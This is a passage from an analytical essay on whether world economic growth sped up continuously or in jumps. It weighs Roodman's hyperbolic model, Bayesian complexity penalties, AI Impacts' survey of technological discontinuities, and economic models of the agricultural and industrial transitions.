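Roodman's estimate is about nine standard errors below 1 and eleven above 0. If his model is right, Garfinkel was correct to reject strict proportionality, but Kremer's theory is still viable, provided that ideas get somewhat harder to find.

It is less clear why the two estimates differ so much. The reason may be that the two fits give different weight to recent growth, which would matter less if a single equation described the whole record well. The change from population to output does not explain the gap, since Roodman got 0.56 when he applied his own method to population, about half of Kremer's 1.03. The older statistical method does not seem to be the whole reason either. When Roodman tried a version of it on simulated histories in which the true B was 0.552, its estimates averaged within 0.02 of that value, with a standard deviation of 0.14, so a result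 above 1 would have been very unusual.

The milder version is also harder to refute. Population rose about 85-fold between 5000 BCE and 1500. Its growth rate should have risen by the same factor if B = 1, but only about twelvefold if B = 0.55, and bad data could hide the smaller rise much more easily.

Garfinkel accepted that whether B is above zero was the more important question, but he wanted to answer it using data from before industrialisation. Everyone agrees that the economy is larger and growing faster now than in 1700. If growth had been constant for millennia and then jumped once, a hyperbolic equation fitted to the whole record would still give a B above zero, because the fast growth all comes when the economy is large. He said that, with accurate data, he would count the record as consistent with hyperbolic growth if the estimate of B for 5000 BCE to 1700 was not significantly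 below 0.5.

This is a good objection to treating the 0.55 figure as evidence against jumps. A fairer test is to fit the model only to data from before the industrial era, then check whether industrial-era growth falls within the normal range of its predictions.

### Did industrialisation break the trend?

Roodman tested the model this way. He estimated it from the figures up to 1700 and simulated many histories from 1700 to 1820. The actual figure for 1820, $741 billion, was higher than about 95% of the simulated ones. He did the same for other dates between 1600 and 2019, each time using only the earlier figures. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though by then the estimates included some of the fast growth of the industrial era. The four values since 1990 were all low compared with the simulations.

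One value at the 95th percentile is weak evidence against the model, because Roodman tested 14 dates and even a correct model would put at least one of them that high about half the time. Runs of high values are stronger evidence. If the model is correct, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a high one should not make the next more likely to be high. This is because each prediction starts from the economy's actual size, which already reflects any earlier good luck. The chance of three values in a row above the 90th percentile, somewhere among the 14 dates, would then be about 1%.

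Roodman also formally tested the model's fit to the whole record, with a similar result. He found no sign that the percentiles were unevenly spread, though he noted that the sample might be too small to reveal any unevenness. But neighbouring percentiles were related, with a p-value of 0.007. If the model were correct, a relation this strong would appear less than 1% of the time.

So something other than the size of the economy kept growth unusually high for two centuries, and something later kept it unusually low. We would expect this pattern if growth had jumped once to a new level and stayed there, because a hyperbolic model would then predict too little growth during the jump and too much afterwards.

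But the continuous hypothesis can also explain the runs if some shocks last for generations, as a change in institutions or attitudes to science might. Roodman's model has no such shocks, since each shock affects later growth only by changing the size of the economy. Falling birth rates, which Kremer's theory predicts once people become rich, are another explanation for the low values of recent decades. The test is therefore stronger evidence against Roodman's equation than against continuous acceleration in general.

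Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past. He thought his model captured the long-term tendency to accelerate and some of the randomness of history, but was too inflexible for an event as large and sudden as the industrial revolution. This concession is significant because he built the model partly to find out whether the revolutions could be ordinary noise around a trend.

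### A million years of very little

The model does worse when it covers a million years. Roodman extended his series back to one million BCE, when perhaps 125,000 early humans produced $50 million a year at subsistence. In one fit to this longer record, reinvestment outweighs steady losses only when output is above about $77 million a year. Our ancestors started below that level, so under this fit they had a 98% chance of never taking off. Of 99 simulated histories, 98 dwindled, and the other exploded within a quarter of a million years. None stayed almost still for most of a million years and then took off.

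With only one figure per decade after 1950, the estimated chance of never taking off is 61%, but its standard error is about 50 percentage points, so the estimate is nearly worthless.

Humanity may have been lucky. Only the descendants of a surviving population could estimate the odds, so a low probability of survival does not by itself refute the model. Roodman allows for this, but he also thinks the model is substantially incomplete. It has a single variable, so it can't represent the Malthusian balance between population and income that kept early societies near subsistence.

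The same weakness appears when Roodman fits the equation to income per person since 10,000 BCE. Income was almost flat for most of that time and then rose steeply. The fitted B is 1.7, and in the median simulated history income explodes before 6600 BCE. Roodman never thought the equation suited income per person well, but the failure matters here because the rise in incomes is the part of the industrial revolution that looks most like a jump.

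His other explanation for the model's failure over a million years is that its parameters may have changed when people acquired language, perhaps 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. He calls this a structural break and prefers to start his series in 10,000 BCE partly to avoid it. The best-developed model of continuous acceleration therefore covers only the last twelve thousand years.

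## Does a hypothesis with jumps start at a disadvantage because it is more complex?

Hanson's preferred formula has eight free parameters and Roodman's equation has four. Christiano begins his case for continuity with this difference, in the comments under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. The jump hypothesis has to spread its prior probability over more combinations of parameter values, so each combination gets less, and he thinks that only a folk sense of sudden revolutions supports it.

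Extra parameters almost certainly make each particular version of a hypothesis less probable. Whether they make the hypothesis as a whole less probable depends on the type of penalty applied to complexity.

### How a free parameter costs probability

Ockham's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (Jefferys and Berger, 1992) describes two ways to express it in probabilities. The first is to give simpler hypotheses a higher prior, which Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1921 to do by counting a law's adjustable parameters. The second doesn't require a prior that favors simplicity. A hypothesis with fewer adjustable parameters usually makes sharper predictions, so it gives more probability to each outcome it allows, and its odds improve more when one of those outcomes occurs.

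Their main example is the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the sun shifts slightly further each century than Newton's theory can explain. A 1921 estimate put the unexplained shift at 41.6 seconds of arc per century, give or take 2. Einstein's general relativity predicts 42.9, with no adjustable quantities. Astronomers had tried to save Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet, a ring of matter around the sun, or a small change to the law of gravity. Each of these ideas had an adjustable quantity that could be set to produce exactly 41.6, or just as easily 10 or 70.

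Jefferys and Berger represented the adjusted Newtonian theories by a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50. This gives a probability density of 0.0056 at the measured value of 41.6, against 0.16 under Einstein's theory. The measurement therefore favours Einstein by 28.6 to 1, although both theories fit it. The standard deviation of 50 was only a reasonable guess, so they tried other widths, but no bell curve centred on zero brought the ratio below about 28. For any symmetrical curve that falls away from zero, the ratio is still at least 15 to 1.

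In the form that fits the record best, the continuous hypothesis also carries a complexity penalty, because it has an adjustable exponent. Kremer's simplest theory requires the exponent B to be exactly 1, but Roodman got a good fit only by letting it vary, and found 0.55. The astronomer Simon Newcomb similarly tried to rescue Newton's law of gravity by suggesting that its exponent might differ slightly from 2.

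The general rule, as MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, states it, is

probability of the data = best-fit likelihood × Occam factor.

The best-fit likelihood is the probability of the data when every parameter has its most favourable value. The Occam factor expresses the complexity penalty as a number. For a single parameter, it is roughly the range of values still plausible after seeing the data, divided by the range plausible before.

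Suppose, for example, that every value of B between 0 and 2 seemed equally plausible at first. Roodman's estimate of 0.552, with a standard error of 0.049, leaves an effective range about 0.12 wide, so the Occam factor is 0.12/2, or 0.06. Leaving B free therefore makes the data about sixteen times less probable than if a theory had fixed B at 0.55 beforehand.

### The class and the instance

The hypothesis that growth changed in some jumps covers many possible histories, and a rise from 0.1% to 2% a year between 1750 and 1900 is only one of them. Christiano himself drew this distinction when another commenter questioned the argument from parameters. He replied that even if the two kinds of model were equally likely to begin with, each particular set of three exponentials would have to be less probable than each particular version of a model with fewer parameters. The commenter agreed, and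 said they were much more confident that some large S-shaped shifts had happened than that any specific three had.

Suppose someone gives each hypothesis a prior of 50% and divides it equally among that hypothesis's versions. If the jump hypothesis has 1,000 versions, each has a probability of 0.05%. If the continuous hypothesis has 20 versions, each has a probability of 2.5%. Each continuous version is then fifty times as probable as each jump version, but the two hypotheses are still equally probable overall.

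Even when two hypotheses have equal priors, the data can favour the simpler one. MacKay illustrates this with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One hypothesis is that each number comes from adding a fixed whole number to the one before. Another is that a cubic formula with fractions in it turns each number into the next. Both can reproduce the sequence perfectly, and MacKay gives them equal priors. But about one in 10,000 versions of the addition rule produces these four numbers, compared with about one in 400 billion versions of the cubic rule. The sequence therefore favours addition by about forty million to one.

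This kind of penalty therefore depends on the data. If the data rule out no values of a parameter, its plausible range is as wide afterwards as before, the Occam factor is 1, and the parameter carries no penalty. This creates a difficulty for Christiano, who relies on priors because the early population figures are so poor. The less those figures narrow down the timing and size of a jump, the smaller the penalty on the jump hypothesis for leaving the timing and size open.

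Giving the jump hypothesis as a whole a lower prior, before any growth data, requires a preference for simplicity of the kind that Wrinch and Jeffreys wanted to build into the prior. That preference is debatable. Jeffreys himself doubted that anyone would ever state it precisely enough to give exact priors to all laws, and Jefferys and Berger regard counting parameters as a useful strategy that cannot be a universal rule. A more complex hypothesis can even be more probable. A hypothesis that allows any number of jumps is more complex than one that allows exactly two, but it can't be less probable, because it includes the other as a special case.

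The automatic penalty doesn't disappear altogether. Figures for the last two centuries are good enough to show roughly when growth sped up and how fast it became, so adding a jump at industrialisation carries a real penalty. The penalty is much smaller for a jump at the start of farming, because the data barely constrain its timing and size.

### An illustration with round numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimated from the record. Suppose the two hypotheses start with equal priors, and the jump hypothesis needs three extra parameters: the date when the industrial transition began, how long it lasted, and the growth rate it led to. Suppose also that each parameter had a plausible range ten times as wide as the range that fits the data. This penalizes the jump hypothesis by a factor of 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000.

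However, world product in 1820, 1870 and 1913 fell in the top tenth of the range Roodman's model predicted, each a one-in-ten result under that model. If the jump hypothesis had made all three results certain, they would favour it by a factor of 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, which would exactly cancel the penalty for complexity.

Historians' dates could then change which hypothesis is favored, though people disagree about whether it is legitimate to use them this way. If the dates narrow the plausible ranges for the transition's date and length by a factor of three each, the penalty falls from 1,000 to about 111.

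| Step | Effect on the jump hypothesis | Odds, jumps to continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Equal priors | none | 1 to 1 |
| Three extra parameters | divide by 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 |
| Three values in the continuous model's top tenth | multiply by 1,000 at most | 1 to 1 |
| Historians' dates narrow two ranges threefold | multiply by 9 | 9 to 1 |

The result is sensitive to these assumptions. If the original ranges were twenty times too wide instead of ten, the penalty would be a factor of 8,000, and if they were five times too wide, it would be 125. A jump hypothesis that gave each high value a probability of one half instead of certainty would gain a factor of only 125 from the three values. MacKay could ignore such details because his sequence gave odds of forty million to one, but with the growth record, the choice of ranges can decide which hypothesis is favored.

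The illustration also uses only three of the fourteen dates that Roodman tested, chosen after seeing which ones were high. Three high results in a row somewhere among the fourteen had a probability of about 1%, so a hypothesis that predicted such a run without giving its date would gain a factor of at most 100. But combining that factor with the full penalty for the date would penalize the hypothesis twice for not saying when the run would come.

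The four low values since 1990 are missing too, and including them would probably help the jump hypothesis. Christiano counts the recent slowdown among the main evidence against continuous acceleration, though he notes that Hanson's version of the jump hypothesis also does badly on it.

A proper comparison would use all fourteen values and both hypotheses. MacKay shows that the full calculation is equivalent to predicting each value from the ones before it and multiplying the probabilities. Roodman's test nearly does this for the continuous hypothesis, but there is no matching set of predictions for a jump hypothesis that includes randomness. A full calculation would also penalize the continuous hypothesis for B, which the illustration does not.

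### Years or doublings

A prior for the date of a jump needs a unit of time. We could treat growth as equally likely to speed up in any year or during any doubling of the economy. The choice greatly affects which parts of history matter. The shares below assume that income per person stayed level between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, while population rose from 4 million to 5 million.

| Period | Share of years since 10,000 BCE | Share of doublings |
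|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BCE | 42% | 2% |
| 5000 BCE to 1820 | 57% | 55% |
| 1820 to 2019 | under 2% | 43% |

The two centuries after 1820 hold about 43% of the evidence if growth is equally likely to speed up in each doubling, but less than 2% if it is equally likely to speed up in each year.

Christiano counts in doublings, so he treats the time before 10,000 BCE, the time from then to 1500, and the time since 1500, when growth plainly accelerated, as roughly equal in importance. He therefore worries less than Garfinkel about bad data on the farming era, which makes up only about a third of the record on this view.

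Garfinkel tested for acceleration by regressing yearly population growth on population size. Using figures up to 1700, he got a plausible range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for plain exponential growth. When he weighted each interval by its length, so that every year counted equally, B was significantly above zero for most of the period, but nearly all of the effect came from one interval, 10,000 to 5000 BCE. When he removed that interval, B was again not significantly above zero until roughly the industrial revolution.

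That interval covers more than two fifths of the years in the regression but only a third of one doubling. Garfinkel thus got his best statistical evidence for early acceleration by counting by years, from a period to which Christiano's method gives almost no weight.

Christiano wanted to know how long it usually takes, from a given moment, for growth to speed up substantially. He thought the way to study this was to look a few doublings ahead and average over each doubling, rather than use yearly growth rates, which also reduces the effect of short-term noise. Garfinkel replied that, with accurate data, a regression that allows for both exponential and hyperbolic growth would be a better test, since one unusually fast millennium could be chance. The two were partly asking different questions. Garfinkel mainly wanted to test Kremer's theory, whose predictions for the farming era differ from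 its rivals', while Christiano wanted a base rate for future accelerations.

Roodman's equation gives a reason to count in doublings of output. Each doubling multiplies the expected growth rate by about the same amount, and random shocks typically move output by about a third over one doubling time, whether that is thousands of years or ten. Each doubling therefore provides about as much information about B as any other. But this is partly because of how Roodman tied the size of the shocks to B.

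Someone who believes in jumps can count in doublings too. If a new mode of growth needs an economy of a certain size, as Hanson suggested, then the size of the economy is a better guide to the timing of revolutions than the calendar. Counting by years also fits the growth record poorly. If growth were equally likely to speed up at any time since 10,000 BCE, the chance that a given acceleration would fall after 1820 is under 2%, yet a large part of the total acceleration happened then. This is a good reason to prefer doublings once we look at the record, but it can't go into a prior that is supposed to come before the record.

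The choice between counting years and counting doublings also changes the complexity penalty. On the estimates Christiano used, world product doubled once between about 1600 and 1800. If the data place the start of the industrial transition somewhere in those two centuries, that range covers one sixtieth of the years since 10,000 BCE, but one of the fifteen or sixteen doublings. The penalty for not knowing the date in advance is therefore about 60 when counting years and about 15 when counting doublings. Christiano counts doublings, which makes his objection to jumps about four times weaker than it would be if he counted years.

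### What other technologies suggest

The commenter who questioned Christiano found the argument from parameters "only mildly compelling", arguing that experience of similar systems should easily outweigh a difference in complexity. If most things that people make improve in jumps, we should expect jumps in economic growth too, however many parameters a model with jumps needs.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is an attempt to count jumps in 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the temperature at which materials superconduct. For each new data point, the researchers calculated how many years the advance would have taken at the earlier rate, and so how far ahead of schedule it came. They also judged whether the earlier trend was regular enough for the point to be a clear break.

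| Size of the discontinuity | Trends with at least one, out of 38 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years ahead | 20 | 53% |
| More than 10 years ahead, clear break | 16 | 42% |
| More than 100 years ahead | 15 | 39% |
| More than 100 years ahead, clear break | 12 | 32% |

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports only ten events that clearly moved a trend ahead by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate. The clearest example is the atomic bomb. Explosives had become about four times as powerful for their weight over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were then more than two thousand times as powerful for their weight as the best earlier explosives. On average, though, large clear jumps accounted for only 14% of the total progress in a trend.

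The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities, so they describe their 32% as something like an upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that about 4 of those, or 8% of the total, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. If we applied these shares directly to economic growth, the prior odds against a jump would be between about 2 to 1 and 11 to 1, a much smaller disadvantage than the factors of 1,000 in the illustration.

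These shares don't carry over easily to the jump hypothesis, because AI Impacts counted sudden jumps in the level of a technology, while the hypothesis is about a change in the growth rate. Under the survey's method, a change in the rate can look like an enormous jump in the level if measurements are far apart. Suppose growth rises overnight from 0.1% to 2% a year, so that each new year brings about twenty years of progress at the old rate. With yearly data, the first new figure would be about 19 years ahead of schedule. With one figure per century, it would be about 1,900 years ahead.

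At least four of the 38 trends in the survey show a change in the rate of progress, which is the pattern the jump hypothesis requires. Book production in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year until 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after that. AI Impacts also notes marked changes in the rate for aircraft and land speed records. Grace thinks that a change in the rate is often the more basic event, and that the discontinuity is only its beginning.

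But, as Hanson argued, a sudden gain in one part of the economy may barely affect the total. Even penicillin, a dramatic medical advance, produced no discontinuity of more than ten years in American deaths from syphilis. Most of the survey's trends concern single products or physical quantities, so they are poor models for world output.

The history of whole industries might be a better guide, but the commenters under Garfinkel's essay disagreed about that history. The critic of the parameter argument thought that most industries grow quickly along an S-curve and then level off. Christiano thought that productivity in most industries improves fairly continuously over decades or centuries, and gave farming, manufacturing, batteries and computer chips as examples. A third commenter supported him by citing studies in which the prices of some technologies follow exponential trends for more than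 thirty years. The critic saw S-curves in many of the graphs from those studies, but admitted that judging by eye was very unreliable.

This evidence also doesn't show how often things that have sped up as much as the economy did so in a few jumps, and how often they did so continuously. AI Impacts' survey can't be used to work this out, because it normally compares new data with a straight line or an exponential curve. It does not count how many of its trends accelerated continuously.

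### When the simplest curve is the wrong one

Garfinkel suspected that the answer would favour jumps. In reply to Roodman, he wrote that when a quantity has recently started to grow much faster, a hyperbola will often be the simplest curve that fits acceptably. But he doubted that extending the hyperbola would usually give good forecasts, because more often there had just been "a kind of phase change".

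Suppose the growth rate is constant, changes once, and then stays constant. Describing this takes three parameters (two growth rates and a date), while a hyperbolic rule for the growth rate needs only two (a constant and an exponent). With plenty of accurate data, the hyperbola would fit badly and lose despite being simpler. MacKay makes the general point that a model whose best fit is very poor loses even if its complexity penalty is small. But with only a few unreliable figures, the hyperbola may fit well enough to win.

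The number of jumps in a historical trend can depend on the curve it is measured against. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven discontinuities between 1637 and 1876 relative to straight or exponential trends, but none relative to a hyperbola, so one smooth curve could replace all eleven jumps. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend for ship size but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one.

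That curve also implied that ships would become infinitely large in the late 1860s. According to Grace, it took about forty years before anyone built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* on many measures. The hyperbola described two centuries of shipbuilding with a very simple formula and then failed as a forecast, much as von Foerster's population curve did. Both failures show that a simple curve with an excellent fit may forecast poorly. They don't prove that the earlier growth came in jumps, because a process can accelerate continuously until it reaches some limit.

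Garfinkel gave no count of cases to support his suspicion, so it is an informed guess. Roodman was open to the suspicion, and said he had started with a hyperbola partly because randomness is hard to add to any growth model, though easier with a simple one.

The philosopher of science Elliott Sober argues in *Ockham's Razors* (2015) that simplicity is not in general a sign of truth. In his view, an appeal to simplicity is justified only when something about the subject supports it, for instance when the simpler hypothesis makes the observations more probable. The automatic razor of Jefferys and Berger meets this condition, but a blanket rule that hypotheses with fewer parameters deserve higher priors would meet it only if we had some reason to think that economic history is simple.

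Sober also defends a more modest use of simplicity, to improve predictions. A model with many parameters tends to fit the noise in old data and so predicts new data badly. One standard correction, the Akaike information criterion, in effect divides a model's likelihood by about 2.7 for each parameter. Three extra parameters would divide it by about 20, compared with 1,000 in the illustration. But the criterion estimates how well a model will predict, not the probability that it is true.

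Some statisticians who study human societies are sceptical too. *Against parsimony, again* (2005), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, grants that simplicity matters for compressing data but expresses little enthusiasm for Ockham's razor in social science and public health. A reader replied that a preference for simplicity is "a prior like any other". If so, Christiano is entitled to hold it, but without a further argument he can't expect it to be shared by Garfinkel, whose instinct is that history is too varied for a single equation.

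Garfinkel and Christiano disagreed about which account is simpler. Garfinkel contrasted simple, unified models with complicated stories involving many factors, and put his own view on the complicated side. Christiano normally thought of it the other way round. He saw the idea that industry was new and changed everything as a single-factor explanation, and thought growth with many separate causes would tend to be continuous unless something made them all change at once.

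## Are there causal reasons to expect growth to change in jumps?

A mechanism that makes growth change quickly would give jumps a higher prior, however many parameters they need. Christiano accepts such a mechanism for the start of farming. But in the comments under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he wrote that nobody has a compelling one for the last ten thousand years, or rather that people have "way too many stories".

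### Food found and food made

Christiano suggests dividing total food into what people find and what they make. The amount they find fluctuates randomly but may have no trend, while the amount they make grows. When farming overtakes foraging, total growth speeds up, as in the example of a fast sector inside a slow one. Christiano adds that better tools also help people find food, which makes the change less sharp. Garfinkel notes that farmers can also build up capital, such as draft animals, in a way that groups on the move can't.

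Chu and Xu (2024) model a similar idea in *From Neolithic Revolution to industrialization*. Foragers share a fixed area of land, so each gets less food as their numbers rise. Farmers each get the same amount as long as there is spare land. Suppose each forager in a valley gets four units of food when there are 1,000 foragers but only two when there are 4,000, and a farmer can always grow two. Nobody farms until the population reaches 4,000. Above that, some people take up farming, and foraging ends when farms fill the valley. Industry has a fixed cost that a small population can't cover, so it begins only at a second, higher threshold. The population may stop growing before it reaches either threshold, and then the next stage never comes.

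This small model produces two revolutions, but growth speeds up only in the second, when industry arrives. Population growth depends on output per person, which falls as foragers multiply, stays level while people switch to farming, and falls again once land is scarce. The switch to farming therefore only keeps growth from slowing. The result looks more like Garfinkel's series of S-curves than Hanson's series of ever faster modes. For farming itself to speed up growth, we would have to add Christiano's assumption that farmers keep getting better at it.

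### A technology that needs no land

*Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998) presents the best-known formal model of a switch to industry. (Gary Hansen is not Robin Hanson, who wrote about growth modes.) In the model, people can make the same good on family farms or in factories. The table gives the share of each input in production and the assumed growth of productivity, meaning output from given inputs.

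| | Capital | Labour | Land | Productivity growth per 35 years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farms | 10% | 60% | 30% | 3.2% | 0.09% |
| Factories | 40% | 60% | none | 51.8% | 1.2% |

Because land is fixed, doubling the labour and capital on farms raises output by only about 62%, while doubling them in factories doubles output. A growing population therefore cancels out the gains from better farming but not the gains from better factories.

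Factories can make a profit only when their productivity, A, passes a threshold:

A > (r/θ)^θ × (w/(1 − θ))^(1 − θ).

Here w is the wage, r is the rent on capital and θ is capital's share in factory production, 0.4. The right-hand side is what a unit of factory output would cost if A were 1. In a Malthusian economy wages and rents stay level, so the right-hand side does too. Since A keeps rising, it must eventually pass this threshold.

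In the simulation, output per worker is flat until that moment. Within three generations, or about a century, farms employ less than 1% of all labour and capital. Output per person eventually doubles every 35 years. The constants that describe technology, preferences and policy stay the same throughout, yet a statistician who saw only the output figures would find a structural break. Jumps in growth therefore don't require an outside shock or a change in these constants.

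The model makes it plausible that a fast-growing technology could stay hidden and then spread within a century, but it gives no reason to expect such a technology in the first place. Hansen and Prescott assume that factory productivity was growing about thirteen times as fast as farm productivity even before there were any factories. At 1.2% a year, factory productivity in the year 800 would have been about 1/150,000 of its level in 1800. The survey chapter *Understanding growth in Europe, 1700-1870* (2009) says that in models of this type technology "just happens". Roodman's complaint about Hanson's exponentials applies here too, since the fast mode is present from the start.

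The date of the switch is also an assumption when economists apply the model to real data. Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020), in *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*, applied it to English data from 1245 to 1845. They argue that the switch could not have come much earlier, because farm productivity peaked around the fifteenth century and then stagnated for 300 years, which gave newer methods time to catch up. But nobody can measure the productivity of factories that didn't exist, so they chose a value that makes factories profitable for the first time in 1745. They then assumed that factory productivity grew by 10% every 25 years until 1870, and by 27% every 25 years from 1895. In the version fitted to England, the acceleration in factory productivity after the switch is therefore also an assumption.

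### Technology, schooling and family size

In *Population, Technology, and Growth*, Galor and Weil (1997) try to explain the technology itself. They start from Kremer's idea that more people produce more inventions, and add parents who choose how many children to have and how much to educate them. Schooling is worth little when farming methods hardly change, because children can learn all they need by watching their parents, but it becomes valuable when methods change quickly and the parents' knowledge goes out of date.

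For most of history, then, progress is slow, parents don't invest in education, and population growth absorbs any extra output. The population slowly rises and invention speeds up with it, though the economy looks permanently stagnant. At some population size, invention becomes fast enough that parents find it worthwhile to educate their children. Educated children invent more, which raises the value of educating the next generation, so growth reinforces itself. At first, richer parents also have more children. Later, education becomes so valuable that they prefer fewer children with more schooling, so population growth falls and incomes rise quickly.

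This mechanism comes closest, of the formal ones here, to what Garfinkel called a new feedback loop. It doesn't require a lucky invention or an existing but unused technology, and it makes growth after the threshold different in kind from growth before it. It also accounts for the fall in birth rates, which Hansen and Prescott took from data and said their theory could not explain.

It is less clear that the theory predicts a jump. Growth is already accelerating before the threshold because the population is rising, and the new loop adds little at first because it starts from almost no schooling. Galor and Weil describe the escape from the Malthusian economy as slow. Total output in western Europe grew by 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1700 and by 0.6% between 1700 and 1820, and average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born at the start of the nineteenth century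 to 9.1 for those born at its end. Someone who believes this theory should expect the causes of growth to change, but have no strong view on whether the change took a few decades or several centuries.

### An economy run on plants and muscle

Before coal, nearly all the energy people used came from plants, which they ate, fed to animals or burned. Wind and water helped, but nobody could store their power or carry it elsewhere. These limits made it very hard to raise energy use per person beyond a certain level, and Garfinkel thinks that fossil fuels removed "a kind of soft ceiling on growth".

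Christiano doubted that the dates fit, since growth sped up before coal mattered and many industries sped up without it. Garfinkel agreed that coal mattered little before the nineteenth century and could not have caused the faster growth between 1500 and 1800. He described a tipping point instead. As he remembered the economic historian Robert Allen's account, expanding trade raised English wages, and high wages together with cheap coal made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines. Those machines, and the organised research that followed, kept growth going after the gains from trade would have run out.

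Christiano answered that if the earlier conditions had already produced a great acceleration, he mostly wanted to understand and forecast that acceleration. This seems right, though incomplete. A ceiling on energy per person limits how rich people can become, but it doesn't tell us much about how fast they approach that limit. Removing the ceiling would explain why growth after 1800 did not fade the way earlier regional bursts had, but not why growth had sped up in the three centuries before.

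Garfinkel's other evidence for ceilings comes from modern countries. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history, although the two countries had a great deal in common, so bad institutions can hold growth far below what is possible. Perhaps every country before 1700 faced similar barriers. But South Korea could copy technology and attract investment from much richer countries, which weakens the comparison. When a barrier fell in the eighteenth century, there was no richer country to copy. Garfinkel counts this as another barrier, but the first country to industrialise could not have removed it.

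### Seven differences between farming and industrial economies

Garfinkel's sense that industry was something new rests on a list. In farming economies before the modern era:

- agriculture made up most of the economy;
- production, and to a large extent transport, depended on energy from plants;
- goods and news travelled at the speed of the wind or of animals;
- nearly everyone was uneducated, poor and largely unfree;
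- many modern financial, legal and political institutions did not exist;
- hatred of commerce and disbelief in progress were much more common;
- scientific research played almost no part in growth.

He found it easy to believe that some of these differences explain why industrial economies can grow faster, but he admitted he might be seeing dividing lines where none exist.

Christiano used the list as an argument against him. A single cause can change suddenly, but if seven causes matter, a sudden jump in growth requires an explanation of why all seven changed at once. If each of seven changes raises the growth rate by half, together they multiply it by about 17, for example from 0.1% to 1.7% a year. Growth accelerates gradually for more than a millennium if one change comes every 200 years, whereas the result is a revolution if all seven come within a century. If the seven dates were independent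 and could fall anywhere in a period of 2,000 years, the chance that they would all fall within 200 years of one another would be about 1 in 150,000.

Garfinkel first replied that nobody thinks the dates are independent. Economic historians often describe a chain reaction in which one change brings on the next, as in Allen's account. He admitted that their diagrams of what caused what are "never all that satisfying", but he thought population was a rather unsatisfying underlying cause too. His second reply was that we can believe the changes came together without knowing why. The forecaster Ege Erdil argued similarly in 2022. He wrote that smaller families, the growth of cities, less authoritarian government and looser sexual norms all came with industry, and that a similar set of changes came with farming. He thought it clear that something discontinuous had happened at both points, although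 he became less sure after Christiano showed him figures for British output.

The second reply is no longer an argument about priors. If the changes happened together for unknown reasons, that is an observation about history and belongs in the likelihood with the rest of the evidence. Christiano made nearly this point when he said that listing the factors "adds nothing to the a priori argument for discontinuity".

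The bundle is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because several of its items are probably results of growth. As people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on food, so agriculture shrinks relative to the rest of the economy, and they can afford more schooling. A smooth acceleration would also bring these changes, and would bring them close together once incomes began to rise quickly. Institutions, attitudes to commerce and progress, and organised research could plausibly have come first. A chain reaction among these is a reasonable guess, and it gives the jump hypothesis some prior support. How much depends on how strongly each change encourages the others, which nobody in the exchange tried to estimate.

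Roodman's reading of the same list favours continuity. Economists normally count institutions and culture as part of "technology", because both affect how much a society gets from its labour and land. More people may also mean more societies that try different arrangements and set examples for others. On that reading, most of Garfinkel's seven differences are products of one accelerating process. Garfinkel was sceptical because he thought structural forces shape institutions and culture much more than a gradual accumulation of ideas does.

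### Takeoff from an unchanging process

Other theories get a sudden-looking takeoff without any change in the rules. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, treat invention as tinkering. People modify a good they already have, as they did with stone hand axes, or combine several, as when gliders and internal combustion engines became the aeroplane. If M is the number of types of goods in the economy, the number added in each period is

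P × (α₁ × M + α₂ × pairs + α₃ × triples + α₄ × foursomes),

where "pairs" means the number of different pairs that can be drawn from M goods, and so on. P times each α is the chance that a given attempt produces something worth having. Larger combinations are never more likely to succeed than smaller ones, and in practice the model ignores combinations of more than four.

The takeoff happens because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of goods, M. Ten goods make 45 pairs and 210 foursomes, while a hundred goods make 4,950 pairs and almost four million foursomes. When there are few goods, most new goods come from modifying single ones, and M grows at a roughly constant rate. When there are many, most come from combinations, and the growth rate rises in proportion to M if pairs dominate, or to the cube of M if foursomes do. Roodman's exponent B therefore moves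 from about 0 towards 3, although the equation and its constants stay the same.

As a simplified example of how this would look in the record, suppose new goods come only from single goods and pairs of goods. Each good has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leading to a new one, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

| Types of goods | Growth rate per year | Years since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
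| 100 | 0.105% | |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | about 2,350 |
| 40,000 | 2.1% | about 640 |

Growth hardly changes for over two thousand years and then rises tenfold in about six centuries. The turn could be sharper with groups of three and four. Someone given this series with realistic errors might well mistakenly attribute the rise to a new mode of growth.

Koppl and colleagues call their explanation deflationary. They argue that takeoff was certain to come eventually and that its arrival in Britain around 1800 was largely an accident. Rulers who seize the profits of invention lower P, which delays the takeoff but can't prevent it. If this is right, the long lists of special causes are mostly irrelevant.

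The model's fit to history is less impressive than its mechanism. To compare the model with world output since the year 1, Koppl and colleagues add capital and labour, and they take population from historical estimates instead of deriving it. Before 1800, output growth was mostly population growth, so much of what the model should explain about that period is supplied as data. The full version also needs nine parameters, one more than Hanson's. The model does show that a single process can produce a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise, so that shape alone is weak evidence for a change of regime.

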